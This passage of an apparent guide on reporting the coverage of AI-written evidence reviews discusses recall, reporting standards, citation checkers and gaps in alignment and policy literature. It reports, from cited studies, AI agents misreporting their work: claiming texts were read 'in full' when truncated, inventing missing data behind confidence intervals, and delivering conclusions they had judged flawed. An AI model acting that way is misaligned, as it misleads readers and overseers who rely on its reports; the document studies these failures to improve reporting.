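The insurer's librarian finds more trials through a Japanese database and a library login, and an analyst picks 12 of them at random. Their mean effect is 0.12, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.04 to 0.28. Even the lower end of that interval is just above the less favourable tipping point, so the insurer can pay for the classes. The effect is probably smaller than the agent reported, though. If the missing trials have a mean effect of 0.12, the effect across all the trials is between 0.24 and 0.30.

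The claim about people over 70 rested on two trials. Five of the 12 new trials enrolled mostly people of that age, and together they show no benefit. The insurer removes the claim and asks the librarian to look for every remaining trial in older people before it offers the classes to this group.

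## Writing a statement of what the search covered

The health insurer knows that its agent reached between 50% and 80% of the evidence on exercise classes. Someone who reads only the agent's report won't know this unless the report includes a coverage statement describing what the agent searched, what it could not reach and how that affects the conclusion.

### What to include

1. **Indexes and dates.** Name each index, the day of the search and any library login. The date matters because indexes change, as when OpenAlex removed millions of abstracts in November 2024.
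2. **Queries by language.** Give the exact text of each query and its number of results.
3. **Depth of reading.** Count the documents the agent read in full and those of which it saw only the abstract. *Retrievable but Unencountered* (2026), a paper on academic ebook collections, adds a third level for sources known only through a mention in another source, and does not use these as evidence.
4. **Documents the agent sought but could not open**, with the reason for each.
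5. **Estimated recall**, with the size and origin of the known set. If there is no known set, say that recall is unknown.
6. **Kinds of evidence that are absent**, such as languages, periods, theses or paper archives.
7. **The effect on each conclusion**, including the tipping point if there is one.

The seventh item belongs next to the conclusion. The others fit in a short paragraph or table, and the full list of queries and documents can go in an attached file.

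The counts should come from the agent's log, because an agent's own account of what it read can be wrong. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight combinations of a model and its operating software on 100 research tasks. One agent reported that it had coded two historical texts "in full", although the pages it fetched were marked as truncated. The automated grader still gave it full marks.

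The reason a report could not be retrieved is hard to reconstruct later. *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* (2025), a systematic review, could not obtain 410 of the 718 reports it sought. For 323 of them, the records show only a combined code for metadata, paywall or "request copy", and for another 34 they show no specific cause. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026) lists many routes its reviewers could use to get a report, but states that there is no complete log of which ones they tried for each of the 527 reports they did not retrieve. An agent's software can compile a list of failed retrievals and their reasons from its log with almost no extra work.

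### "Not found" and "does not exist"

Suppose an agent looks for a trial of a drug in children and finds none. How much this lowers the chance that a trial exists depends on the agent's recall. Let p be the probability, before the search, that exactly one such trial exists, and r the agent's recall for trials of this kind. After an empty search the probability is:

p(1 − r) / (1 − pr)

If a trial has a 50% chance of existing and a search with 95% recall doesn't find it, the probability that it exists falls to 5%, and the agent has good grounds to doubt that it does. If recall is 40%, the probability falls only to 38%.

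An empty search is stronger evidence against the existence of several trials than against the existence of just one. If the agent has a recall of 40% and finds or misses each trial independently, the chance that it misses all of five trials is 0.6⁵, or 8%. But if all five are in Chinese journals that the index lacks, the agent will miss all of them.

The report should therefore describe the search instead of making a claim about the world. "No trial has tested this drug in children" becomes "A search of PubMed and OpenAlex in English on 3 March 2026 found no trial of this drug in children." *Retrievable but Unencountered* asks readers to treat each of its negative statements as "not located under the protocol above". Putting the limits in the sentence itself is safer, because people who quote a sentence often leave out the methods section that qualifies it.

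### What the standards require

PRISMA 2020 is a 27-item checklist for reporting systematic reviews. It requires authors to name every database, say when they last searched it and give their full search strategies. Its flow diagram counts records at each stage, and one box gives the number of "reports not retrieved", which the reviewers wanted to read but could not get. The diagram has space to explain why reviewers excluded reports they had read, but not why they could not get others. PRISMA-S, a 16-item extension from 2021, covers the search in more detail, including limits on language or date and the removal of duplicates, but has no item on obtaining full texts.

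The RAISE recommendations (Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis) cover the use of AI in such reviews. *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, by Thomas and Hair, describes their history. The RAISE team posted a single paper in September 2024 and a second version, made up of three papers, in summer 2025. The team has since updated the second version twice and submitted it to *Research Synthesis Methods*. The three papers give recommendations for each role, guidance on building and testing tools, and guidance on choosing them.

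In autumn 2025 Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, the healthcare evidence organisation JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence endorsed RAISE's aims in a joint *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng and colleagues, 2025). It makes authors responsible for their synthesis whatever tools they use. They should report:

- the tool's name, version and date of use
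- its purpose
- the evidence that it is sound
- any interest they have in it
- its limitations and possible biases, with a comment on the potential impact of each

The four organisations call on tool developers to publish how a tool works, how it performed in tests and what its limitations and biases are. They can refuse to publish an author's review, but they have no similar power over developers.

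None of these standards requires a full statement of coverage:

| Content | Who has to report it |
|---|---|
| Indexes, dates and queries | Authors, under PRISMA 2020 and PRISMA-S |
| Number of reports not retrieved | Authors, under PRISMA 2020 |
| Reasons for each failure | Nobody |
| Full text or abstract only | Nobody |
| Recall | Nobody, although RAISE advises people who test search tools to compare the results with a "gold standard" set |
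| Kinds of evidence absent | Authors, but only as part of a general duty to discuss limitations |
| Effect on the conclusion | Authors, under the joint statement, for limitations of the AI tool |

Flemyng and colleagues mention English-only and open-access-only data as possible biases in the data used to train and test a tool. But a developer could test a tool on a balanced set of documents and then connect it to an index with few Chinese journals. The joint statement also tells authors to declare AI that "makes or suggests judgements". Its examples include deciding which studies are eligible and drafting conclusions, but not searching, so authors who use an agent only to find studies might think they don't need to declare it.

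According to Cochrane, there was also no consensus in 2025 on how accurate an AI tool should be, although authors often ask. Newer proposals may close some of these gaps. *PRISMA-LLM* (2026) offers a checklist for AI-assisted reviews, based on an analysis of published papers. It reports four recurring concerns: performance below a high bar, limited validation, sensitivity to prompts or settings, and small or narrow datasets.

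### A review that describes its 687 missing reports

Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve the quality of AI-written code. Claude Opus 5.5 screened the records and extracted the data, and Kadam reviewed its decisions. Full texts came only from free sources, and 687 of the 1,777 reports sought (39%) could not be retrieved. A supplementary table describes them, and the main text gives these figures:

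| Grouped by | Reports |
|---|---|
| **Year** | 579 from 2025 or 2026 |
| **Type** | 327 conference or workshop papers, 199 journal articles, 99 preprints or repository deposits |
| **Publisher** | 172 from IEEE and 62 from Springer among those without a free copy |
| **Access** | 305 with no free copy, 90 with a free PDF, 154 with only a free landing page |

The access figures come from Unpaywall, a database of free copies of articles, which listed a copy for 244 of the missing reports (36%). Someone could still try to fetch these by hand. Such a database also helps during the search. *PARIS* (2026), which presents an AI system for writing systematic reviews, reports that one round of retrieval without Unpaywall or publisher access obtained full text for only 30.6% of records.

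Kadam also gives two estimates of recall and explains why the higher one is too generous. The final search found 30 of 32 known studies (94%), but Kadam had revised the search terms after seeing which of the 32 the first version missed. A separate check of 21 journals and conferences found 16 relevant papers that the search had missed, against 55 that it had found, for a recall of 77% (55/71).

The review is less clear about how many relevant studies it is missing. Of the 1,090 reports read, 628 (58%) qualified. If the same share of the 687 unread reports would have qualified, the review is missing about 400 studies. That share can vary greatly, however. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* (2026), a review of AI methods for producing brain scans, examined 341 reports available only through subscriptions or similar barriers. Only 45 (13%) were eligible,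 so counting all 341 would overstate the missing evidence about sevenfold. But those 45 differed systematically from the open studies on the variable the review measured.

Kadam acknowledges that journals and conferences without free copies may be under-represented. A recount is somewhat reassuring because techniques improved the quality they targeted in 74.8% of cases in peer-reviewed studies and 76.1% overall, and most of the missing reports are conference papers or journal articles. But the recount could include only studies with a retrievable full text, so it cannot rule out a difference like the one in the brain scan review. The abstract mentions the 628 studies but not the 687 missing reports, and its readers need both numbers.

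### A disclosure that did not repair the result

One task in the tests by Fei and colleagues required the climate footprint of argan oil, in kilograms of CO₂ equivalent per litre. The agent, running on GLM-5.2, found a relevant paper but could not read its methods and data because of a paywall. It also found no figure for the energy needed to press argan kernels, so it substituted a range taken from rapeseed and coconut, 0.03 to 0.05 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. It chose its own values for transport and roasting. It listed the substitution as a limitation.

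The run scored 0.26 out of 1. Fei and colleagues judged that the disclosure did not make up for the unopened sources, because the footprint depends on the figures the agent lacked. They also faulted the agent for not trying the standard databases of production data, so the paywall was only part of the problem. An honest report could have omitted the footprint for argan oil or given a clearly labelled calculation for a hypothetical oil that takes as much energy to press as rapeseed. The agent could also have asked a person to obtain the paper.

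In another run, an agent was pooling studies of weight gain, but its tool could not read results tables stored as images. The agent assumed a typical weight for the control group, reconstructed the missing averages and reported an effect with a confidence interval. A reader would assume the interval came from real measurements.

In 82.5% of the 800 runs, the agent identified a serious flaw in its own work but delivered its conclusion unrevised. This figure comes from an AI judge that agreed well with human experts on a sample of 50 runs, though Fei and colleagues have less confidence in its labels for this group of failures than for others.

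### Citations that a checker could not open

Automated citation checkers look up each reference in a report and flag those that seem invented. A checker that treats every failed lookup as a sign of invention will also flag real works that it could not reach.

İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, corrects an error of this kind. The first version, from January 2026, reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models led to no existing document. İlter replaced it in November. The software had garbled many references while extracting them from PDFs, and none of the 939 "phantom" citations was fabricated. A new audit, using references taken from the papers' source files, found 13 fabrications among 9,012 references (0.14%) and 19 real works that were missing from the indexes searched automatically. The new version classes a reference as "not found"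 only if every lookup was completed, and as "not checked" if any lookup failed.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, found that lookups in five databases matched a person's verdict for only 46% of 50 citations. Adding a language model that could search the web raised this to 96%, but a checker that approved everything would have scored 88%, because 88% of the citations were real.

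The same study shows that the label "unverifiable" mixes citations that nobody could confirm or refute with ones whose sources the checker could not access. The model applied it to 188 of the 6,852 citations in one re-check, and for 45 of these (24%) it noted that a website had refused access. The true number may be higher, since it may not have noted every refusal. Medical citations were labeled unverifiable more often than those in other academic fields (3.6% against 2.1%), partly because the checker met more paywalls. Someone who takes "unverifiable" to mean "suspicious" would therefore distrust medical reports more, partly because of publishers' access rules.

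Court opinions pose a similar problem. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) points out that US opinions are in the public domain, but the official federal system charges by the page and commercial services can charge up to $100 per query. Improving the model would not give it access to the text of these opinions.

*GhostCite* (2026) recommends checking several databases because a missing record in any one is ambiguous. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) advises assessors of dissertations to send failed references to a person instead of rejecting them automatically. A checker needs at least these four verdicts:

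| Verdict | What happened | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The checker opened the source and found support for the claim | Nothing |
| Exists, not opened | The checker found a record but could not read the text | Have someone with access check the claim |
| Not found | Every lookup worked, and none returned the source | Search other indexes and ask the author for a copy |
| Not checked | A lookup failed | Run it again |

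### A model statement

A typical vague statement runs as follows:

> This review may have missed some articles because not all journals are freely accessible.

Published reviews contain similar sentences. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) warns that its web-based discovery, emphasis on English and source restrictions "can omit relevant studies". That is honest, but a reader cannot tell how many studies the review may have missed.

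The "Spanish plume" test supplies figures for a better one. This statement describes the run of Codex without a library login:

> In July–August 2026 Codex searched for the English phrase "Spanish plume" in Google Scholar, Web of Science and the journals of the American and Royal Meteorological Societies. It had no library login, Google Scholar interrupted it with a CAPTCHA, and Web of Science requires a subscription. Codex found 42 of the 102 peer-reviewed articles (41%) on a list compiled by a human team: 5 of the 18 from before 2000, 21 of the 57 from 2000 to 2019 and 16 of the 27 from 2020 to 2023. A second run with a university login found 82, so barriers to access probably explain most of the gap. The list leaves out an unknown number of theses, reports and articles that describe the weather pattern under another name. Articles from 2020 onwards make up 38% of those Codex found but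 26% of the full list, so this review probably exaggerates the recent growth of interest. It also cannot show that a question about the Spanish plume is unstudied.

A complete statement would also report from the log how many articles the agent read in full, how many it saw only as abstracts, and how many requests failed for each reason. The report's summary needs only one sentence: "This history draws on about four in ten of the known articles and under-represents those from before 2020."

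### Whether readers notice

Experiments suggest that readers respond to caveats when they see them, so a coverage statement can help readers as well as protect the writer, though some people may skip it. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people. Participants noticed when a figure came with a statement of its uncertainty, and their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly. The drop came mostly from uncertainty expressed in words instead of numbers, which is a reason to prefer "42 of 102" to "some articles". Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019) found that caveats in science news made readers more cautious without making them less interested.

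Where the caveat appears also matters. Boutron, Altman and colleagues (2014) gave 300 clinicians abstracts of cancer trials whose main result was not statistically significant. Some abstracts presented the treatment favourably, and others reported the same results neutrally. Clinicians who read the favourable version rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10. Since the wording of a summary swayed even trained readers, a caveat that appears only in a later section may come too late.

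None of these experiments tested coverage statements in AI-written reports, and people who read such reports to save time may be less attentive than study participants. The objection is therefore a good reason not to rely on a separate limitations section. In one run that Fei and colleagues describe, an agent reviewed its own work and called its main finding "uninterpretable" because the model it used for comparison had barely worked. The abstract still opened with that finding, a 22.4% improvement.

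The agent's software could prevent this whether or not anyone reads the statement. Fei and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a system could block a report until the agent changes either the result or the claim. For coverage, the software would block any conclusion whose tipping point lies within the plausible range for the missing studies, until the agent obtained more of those studies or weakened the conclusion.

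## Judging AI syntheses in alignment and policy research

Paywalls and blocked websites explain much of what agents miss in subjects such as meteorology. They matter less in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, because researchers post most of their work free online. The gaps there come from posts that scholarly indexes leave out and results that companies never publish. Public policy research depends on official documents, which can be hard to find or machine-read, and on knowledge of how rules work in practice, which may be unwritten.

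### Where alignment research appears

Researchers in alignment and the wider field of AI safety, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems, write conference papers and preprints, but also laboratory reports, company blog posts and posts on two online forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual guide, links to about 800 such items. According to its *Methodology* page, the compilers drew on every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, and every paper by about 120 safety researchers. They also used all posts on the Alignment Forum, all LessWrong posts filed under "AI", a year of Twitter and several lists of links that other people maintain.

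Few papers on these subjects are unavailable in full text. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers on AI safety and AI ethics for *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* and failed to get the full text of only 19 (0.5%). For a review of AI-written code, Kadam could not get 39% of the reports sought. The difference is partly due to method, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took many of the safety papers from the websites of laboratories and researchers, who post free copies.

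Forum posts usually have no DOI, so databases built on Crossref rarely list them. A web search can find them, but software overlooks some. The compilers of the shallow review used a program and a language model to go through more than 3,000 links. After noticing systematic omissions, they ran a more cautious automatic filter and then checked the links by hand. Where a research project seemed to have produced nothing public, they usually asked the people involved. They also sent the draft to 50 specialists. Even so, they warn readers not to infer much from the absence of a paper or a researcher.

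*How much of AI labs' research is safety* (Finke, 2026) shows how one overlooked website can put a conclusion in doubt. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, and had a language model judge from each title whether the item was about safety. Anthropic's share fell over time, which Finke called the biggest surprise. A commenter pointed out that Anthropic publishes many safety posts only on a separate alignment research site, which Finke's program had probably not visited. The commenter listed 15 examples, and Finke agreed that the count needed a second version. If, for example, 20 of Anthropic's 40 most recent posts in the sample were about safety, adding 15 more would raise the share from 50% to 64%, so the decline might shrink or disappear.

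Another commenter pointed out that AI companies publish little of their work on making their best models more capable, a gap that no program can fill. Leaving out that work makes safety's share of research look too high, while leaving out the alignment site makes it look too low. An agent that added the missing safety posts would cover the published work better, but its estimate of how the companies divide their effort could become less accurate.

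Safety results go unpublished too. The shallow review lists organisations that were active in 2025 but produced no public technical work, and because it used only public information, it describes its coverage as "off by some additional unknown factor". Safety researchers at DeepMind have told Finke that permission to publish is hard to get. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes four levels of disclosure for results that are commercially confidential or dangerous to spread. If companies used such a scheme to announce at least that a study exists, an agent could count studies it cannot read.

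Navaie also coded ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. Navaie coded the papers alone, and with a sample of ten, the true share of papers citing such evidence could be as high as 28%. If the finding holds more widely, an agent will seldom find a second laboratory's evidence on the same claim. It may instead find one experiment three times, as a preprint, a company blog post and a forum post. Unless it counts these as a single study, one laboratory's result will look like a consensus.

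The gap in other languages is harder to estimate. The shallow review searched arXiv with English terms. For AI policy, a rough estimate comes from the calculation used for medical journals in the earlier comparison with Wanfang. It suggests that OpenAlex has about 3% of the articles in China's core politics and law journals, which makes it a poor basis for a synthesis on Chinese AI regulation. The gap in technical alignment is probably smaller, because Chinese machine learning researchers often publish in English.

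A language search plan needs care with ambiguous terms. The Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security", so a query for 人工智能安全 ("AI safety") also returns work on protecting AI systems from attack. The English word "alignment" also refers to comparing sequences, such as strands of DNA, and the compilers had to filter out papers about that.

### Four librarian agents and one shared survey

Some AI agents now do alignment research, starting from a synthesis that other agents wrote. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a system that looks for ways to train small open models out of one fault at a time, such as sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong.

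Before the research begins, four agents called librarians survey earlier work. Together they cover general methods of safety training, methods and benchmarks for the particular fault, its causes and the pitfalls of measuring it, and recent work in neighbouring areas. Each librarian searches the web, reads the papers it finds and writes one entry per method into a shared survey. Each entry gives the method's main idea, the conditions under which it should help, the training objective and the settings needed to repeat it. The librarians read the survey before adding to it to avoid duplicates.

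Five researcher agents then work in parallel for up to 48 hours. At the start of each round, an agent reads the survey and a leaderboard of the methods tried so far, searches the web again, ranks a few candidate methods, and writes up the one it ranks highest. It then trains the model with that method, and a separate program scores the result on several benchmarks. Each round is a new session, and the agent carries over only a file of notes on its own attempts, so it rereads the survey each time.

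Suppose a librarian misses a forum post reporting that a popular training method stops working in long conversations. The librarian's survey then recommends the method without the warning, and all five researchers read that recommendation at the start of every round. One of them tries the method and cites the survey's papers in its write-up. If the method scores well on short conversations, it rises on the leaderboard, and the other agents extend its code. By then, one agent's omission has affected the choice of method, the code and the cited literature.

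Several features of the design limit the damage. The survey stays open, so any researcher can add what the librarians missed. During a run on sycophancy, one researcher added an entry on preserving a model's general abilities, based on two preprints and a company's blog post. The benchmarks also test each method directly. Chen and colleagues try the leading methods on another benchmark that the agents never see and in simulated multi-turn conversations, which might expose the weakness in the example. But these tests cannot reveal a good method that nobody tried, because the scores can keep rising without it.

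Chen and colleagues tested how much the literature review matters by removing parts of the system in runs on sycophancy. They scored each run by how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score its methods closed. Without the literature review, this share fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. Without the forum where the agents share findings, it fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Removing internet access made no detectable difference, which suggests that the researchers' own searches corrected few of the review's omissions. But each condition ran only once, and the complete system's score differed by six points between the two comparisons, so chance could explain much of these effects.

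The agents used very similar methods. On sycophancy, 98% of them trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on a 2023 paper. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one of two answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this similarity to the dominant literature. The literature did not fully determine the agents' choices, since they switched methods on two other faults when an alternative scored better.

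Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from an idea by an experienced safety researcher and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups performed about equally well. This gives some reassurance, because the first group should have done better if the survey had left out something important that the researchers knew. But the researchers had probably read the same published papers, so this comparison cannot detect gaps that people and agents share. It also covers only problems with good benchmarks, whereas an agent that writes a literature review has no score to show that something is missing.

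### When an agent calls a result new

An agent that reports a discovery has to check whether someone else made it first. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) let large groups of agents choose their own problems within a given scope, such as a topic in optimization theory or physical science. The agents usually built a collection of papers before starting. Within weeks they had material for 45 papers, 22 of them complete drafts, along with proposals for laboratory experiments.

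Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that a claim of novelty, including those about their own agents' results, is relative to what the search could reach. "New" means that nobody found the result in the sources accessible at the time, and this can change when more sources open up. Access also matters earlier, because the agents took their problems and techniques from the collection. If a paper stating an open problem was out of reach, the agents could not try to solve it.

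But they also say that, with access, their agents searched more widely than they could themselves, reading more papers, faster and across more fields. An agent's claim of novelty may therefore rest on a better search than a human author's would. The comparison is the impression of two researchers who had not yet reviewed most of the output and did not measure the difference.

Gusev and Bernal Neira cite tests of automated novelty checks. In one, a tool found every exact copy of an earlier claim, nearly all paraphrases and about three quarters of the claims whose parts were spread over several papers. In another, a tool missed an earlier source because it was not in the collections searched. By the formula for empty searches, if a tool would find an earlier result three times out of four, finding nothing lowers the chance that one exists from 50% to 20%. If any earlier result would be in a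 company's internal files, which the tool cannot search, the chance stays at 50%.

Unpublished work is common enough in alignment to affect how an agent should write. A company may have tried a training method, found that it failed and never mentioned it. The agent can write "Searches of arXiv, the Alignment Forum and five laboratories' websites on 1 December 2026 found no earlier test" instead of "This is the first test of the method." Gusev and Bernal Neira want everything that counts as public knowledge to be readable by people and machines, but they accept that research can be private. Their remedy would help most in subjects with many paywalls, but it would not make unpublished research available, which is the main gap in alignment.

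### How venues shape maps of AI safety and AI ethics

Researchers also produce syntheses of a whole field, which show who works on what. AI ethics, which deals mainly with present harms such as biased decisions, and AI safety, which deals more with the risks of increasingly capable systems, have a long-running dispute over priorities. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mapped the two fields, and so did Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They chose their sources differently:

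| | Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | Roytburg and Miller |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics papers | 1,775, the full proceedings of two ethics conferences | 2,959, from 12 conferences |
| Safety papers | 1,780, from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and researchers | 2,874, from the same 12 conferences |
| Papers on both | No separate group | 609 |
| Preprints | Included for safety | Excluded |
| Main result | 95.4% of papers are disengaged from the other field | 83.1% of collaborations stay within one field |

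In both maps the two fields are almost the same size, but that is weak evidence of their true sizes. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's ethics total depends on how many papers two conferences accepted, and their safety total on which laboratories and people they included. They added preprints for safety because the field has no peer-reviewed conference of its own and its researchers often publish elsewhere. Ethics papers in philosophy or law journals are missing unless they also appeared at one of the two conferences.

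Roytburg and Miller left out arXiv for three reasons: preprints have not passed peer review, many reappear at conferences and would be counted twice, and they could not feasibly search all of arXiv without distorting the network they wanted to study. These reasons are sensible for a study of who works with whom, but the resulting map excludes laboratory reports and forum posts, while the two main ethics conferences are among the 12 it covers. A topic that safety researchers discuss mostly on the Alignment Forum would look neglected on this map, and a funder might wrongly conclude that nobody works on it.

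The percentages also depend on definitions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, score how far each paper engages with the other field and combines the two fields' concerns. They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a paper that never mentions the other field gets the lowest engagement score whatever the reason. A paper on a narrow technical problem may have no reason to discuss the dispute. Roytburg and Miller labelled papers by keywords. By that measure, 51% of authors with at least two papers had a mixed record, so the data also suggest that about half of the regular authors have touched on both subjects.

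How a literature map defines its field can matter as much as which venues it covers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, began as a safety topic and became standard practice. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts 25 arXiv papers on RLHF in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, and the 2025 total nearly equals Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's entire safety collection. Whether a map includes those papers determines how fast safety research seems to be growing and what it seems to be about.

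An agent asked how AI safety research divides its effort may repeat one of these percentages without explaining the choices behind it. A reader can test the figure by having the agent count again with and without preprints and posts. If the answer changes, the report should give both counts and name the venues.

### One alignment question, checked

In an invented example, a foundation considers funding work on activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals while it runs. The foundation asks an agent whether the method reduces sycophancy. The agent searches OpenAlex and arXiv, finds 24 studies and reports that 15 of them (63%) found a clear reduction.

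A staff member has the agent search the two forums and all the websites of five laboratories, and it finds 16 more documents. Seven of these describe experiments already on the list. The other nine are new studies, and only two found a clear reduction, so the share falls to 17 of 33 (52%). Forum posts vary in rigour, so the staff member reads all nine and finds that each gives enough detail to judge.

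The foundation then writes to ten researchers. Three reply and describe four unpublished experiments, none of which worked. The count is now 17 of 37 (46%), so "most studies" is no longer true. Nobody knows how many other failures are unpublished, so the report says that the method's record is probably worse than the published studies suggest. The foundation decides to pay for a replication before it funds anything larger.

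### Official documents and local rules

Much of the evidence for policy is grey literature from ministries, agencies and charities, and an AI agent can miss the contents of a report even when a government publishes it openly. The Department for Education's *Evidence-informed policymaking and fast-changing technology* (2026) proposes principles for using evidence on subjects such as AI in schools. Its page on the British government's website describes it in one sentence, and the report itself is a PDF at a different address. An agent that opens only the page gets some text and no error, so it may cite the report without having read it. The page is also labelled "Applies to England", which an agent answering a question about Scottish schools would have to notice.

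Local laws are scattered across state, county and city websites, and they change, so an agent needs the version in force on a given date. Gaps are easier to find in a report on laws than in one on research papers, because anyone can list the places that could have a law. Few other subjects offer such an exact list. If a question concerns all 50 US states and a report covers 43, it either missed the other seven or found that they have no such rule, and a reader can check each one.

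Evidence from low-income countries is harder to list. Much of it is in ministry reports and evaluations that aid donors commission, and institutions with small budgets put less of their material online. The missing studies may also differ a great deal from those the agent reaches, which is the second factor in the bias formula. A school feeding programme, for example, may do much more for attendance where many children come to school hungry. The EPPI Centre, a British evidence-review group, has a page of information resources on low-resource settings and an archive of its reviews on international development. Both are good places to start, though a national ministry may know of reports that no international collection holds.

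Governments also remove pages, often after a change of leadership. The removed pages probably concern programmes that the new leaders oppose, so the remaining pages could lean towards current policy. Web archives keep copies of many deleted pages, but an agent can use them only if it has the old address and its instructions allow it to open addresses that no search returned. A person can look up a dead link in an archive and give the agent the copy.

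### What 232 child care rules left out

Complete coverage of the rules does not show how they work. In *Perils of the New Armchair Scholarship*, the historian Dan Cohen (2026) tested this on a subject outside his expertise, asking Claude to help with a paper on how state child care policies affect American children and their families. Claude collected 232 state statutes and regulations from Policy Commons, a database of policy documents. Cohen asked for a table, and within minutes Claude produced a full report comparing the states on matters such as the number of infants per adult, group sizes, licences, staff qualifications and sleep rules.

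Cohen thought the result was a decent review and showed it to his wife, a scholar of early childhood programmes. The data were mostly correct, and Claude had invented nothing. But she found its conclusions about trends and effects clumsy and too broad. She also knew how child care centres can depart from written policy, and she noticed missing details that neither Cohen nor Claude had spotted.

Part of the problem was that Cohen asked about effects on families, but the agent read rules. A statute shows how many infants one adult may look after, but not whether a centre keeps to that number when a worker is ill. Inspection records, surveys of centres and studies of children's development could help to answer the question, but more statutes would not.

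This was one informal trial with one expert, who knew where the report came from, and Cohen does not list the errors she found. The trial also did not compare the report with what a newcomer to the subject would have written in a week. It does show that checking the facts was not enough, because the report's data were mostly right and its conclusions still failed. Cohen expects more such papers, since an agent makes it easy to write from whatever data are at hand and to think less about what is missing.

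### Government use of AI evidence reviews

Officials have begun to use similar tools for real decisions. Nesta, a British innovation charity, runs Policy Atlas, an AI tool that finds and summarizes policy evidence from around the world. Kanders (2026), in *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?*, describes a year of research on the tool. In the summer of 2025, Nesta showed an early version to people with government experience, then let officials try a later version on live policy questions for several weeks. Users so far include 40 people at the UK's Department of Health and Social Care. Nesta learned from usage data, messages and short interviews.

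Such feedback shows whether officials find a tool useful, but it is a weak test of coverage because users cannot easily notice a missing document. Kanders stresses that policymakers work under time pressure with limited information, which leaves them little time to check for gaps. This pressure is also the best argument for the tool. An official who would otherwise read the first three reports from a web search may well be better informed by an agent that finds half of the relevant literature, as long as the official knows how much is missing.

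Fewer rules cover AI syntheses made for internal government use than cover published reviews. The joint statement by Cochrane and its partners applies to people who write evidence syntheses, so an official who uses an agent for an internal briefing can easily fall outside it. The EPPI Centre now has an AI Lab that works on the responsible development, evaluation and use of AI in evidence reviews, but it cannot set rules for ministries. A department can set its own terms when it buys a tool or commissions a review. The most useful terms would be a coverage statement, a test against a known set that includes grey literature, and the right to inspect the agent's log.

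### Demonstrated and plausible harms

For a coverage gap to do harm, an agent has to miss something, the omission has to change a conclusion, and someone has to act on that conclusion. The evidence gets weaker at each step. Automated searches have clearly missed alignment research, as Finke and the shallow review both report. Changed conclusions are rarer. An expert rejected Claude's conclusion on child care, and Finke's conclusion on Anthropic is in doubt until someone repeats the count. None of these cases shows that a funder or a government made a worse decision as a result.

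The plausible harms are more serious. If companies publish the safety methods that work and keep quiet about those that fail, a synthesis will overrate the methods, much as medical reviews do when null results stay unpublished. Outsiders cannot measure this bias because they do not know how many methods failed. A laboratory could also waste months on an experiment that a competitor has already tried in private. In policy, a ministry in a poor country might copy a programme whose evidence comes almost entirely from rich countries. These possibilities justify a few checks, but not the assumption that every AI synthesis in these fields is wrong.

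### A checklist for alignment

1. Search arXiv, the Alignment Forum, LessWrong and every website that each laboratory maintains, including separate research blogs.
2. Count experiments instead of documents, and merge the preprint, blog post and forum post of the same study.
3. Record which organisation ran each study and whether anyone outside it has repeated the result.
4. Ask several researchers about failed and unpublished experiments.
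5. Search in Chinese with Chinese terms, above all for questions about regulation.
6. Replace "first" and "new" with the places searched and the date.
7. For any figure about the field as a whole, name the venues and recount with a different set.

### A checklist for policy

1. List every place the question covers, and check that the report has a document for each or explains why not.
2. Make sure the agent opened the report itself and not only the page that announces it, and note where and when it applies.
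3. Search the ministries, donors and national databases of the countries concerned.
4. Look up dead links in a web archive, and save a copy of every official page that a conclusion depends on.
5. Mark whether each conclusion rests on written rules, observed practice or measured effects.
6. Have someone who runs, inspects or studies the service read the conclusions before anyone acts on them.
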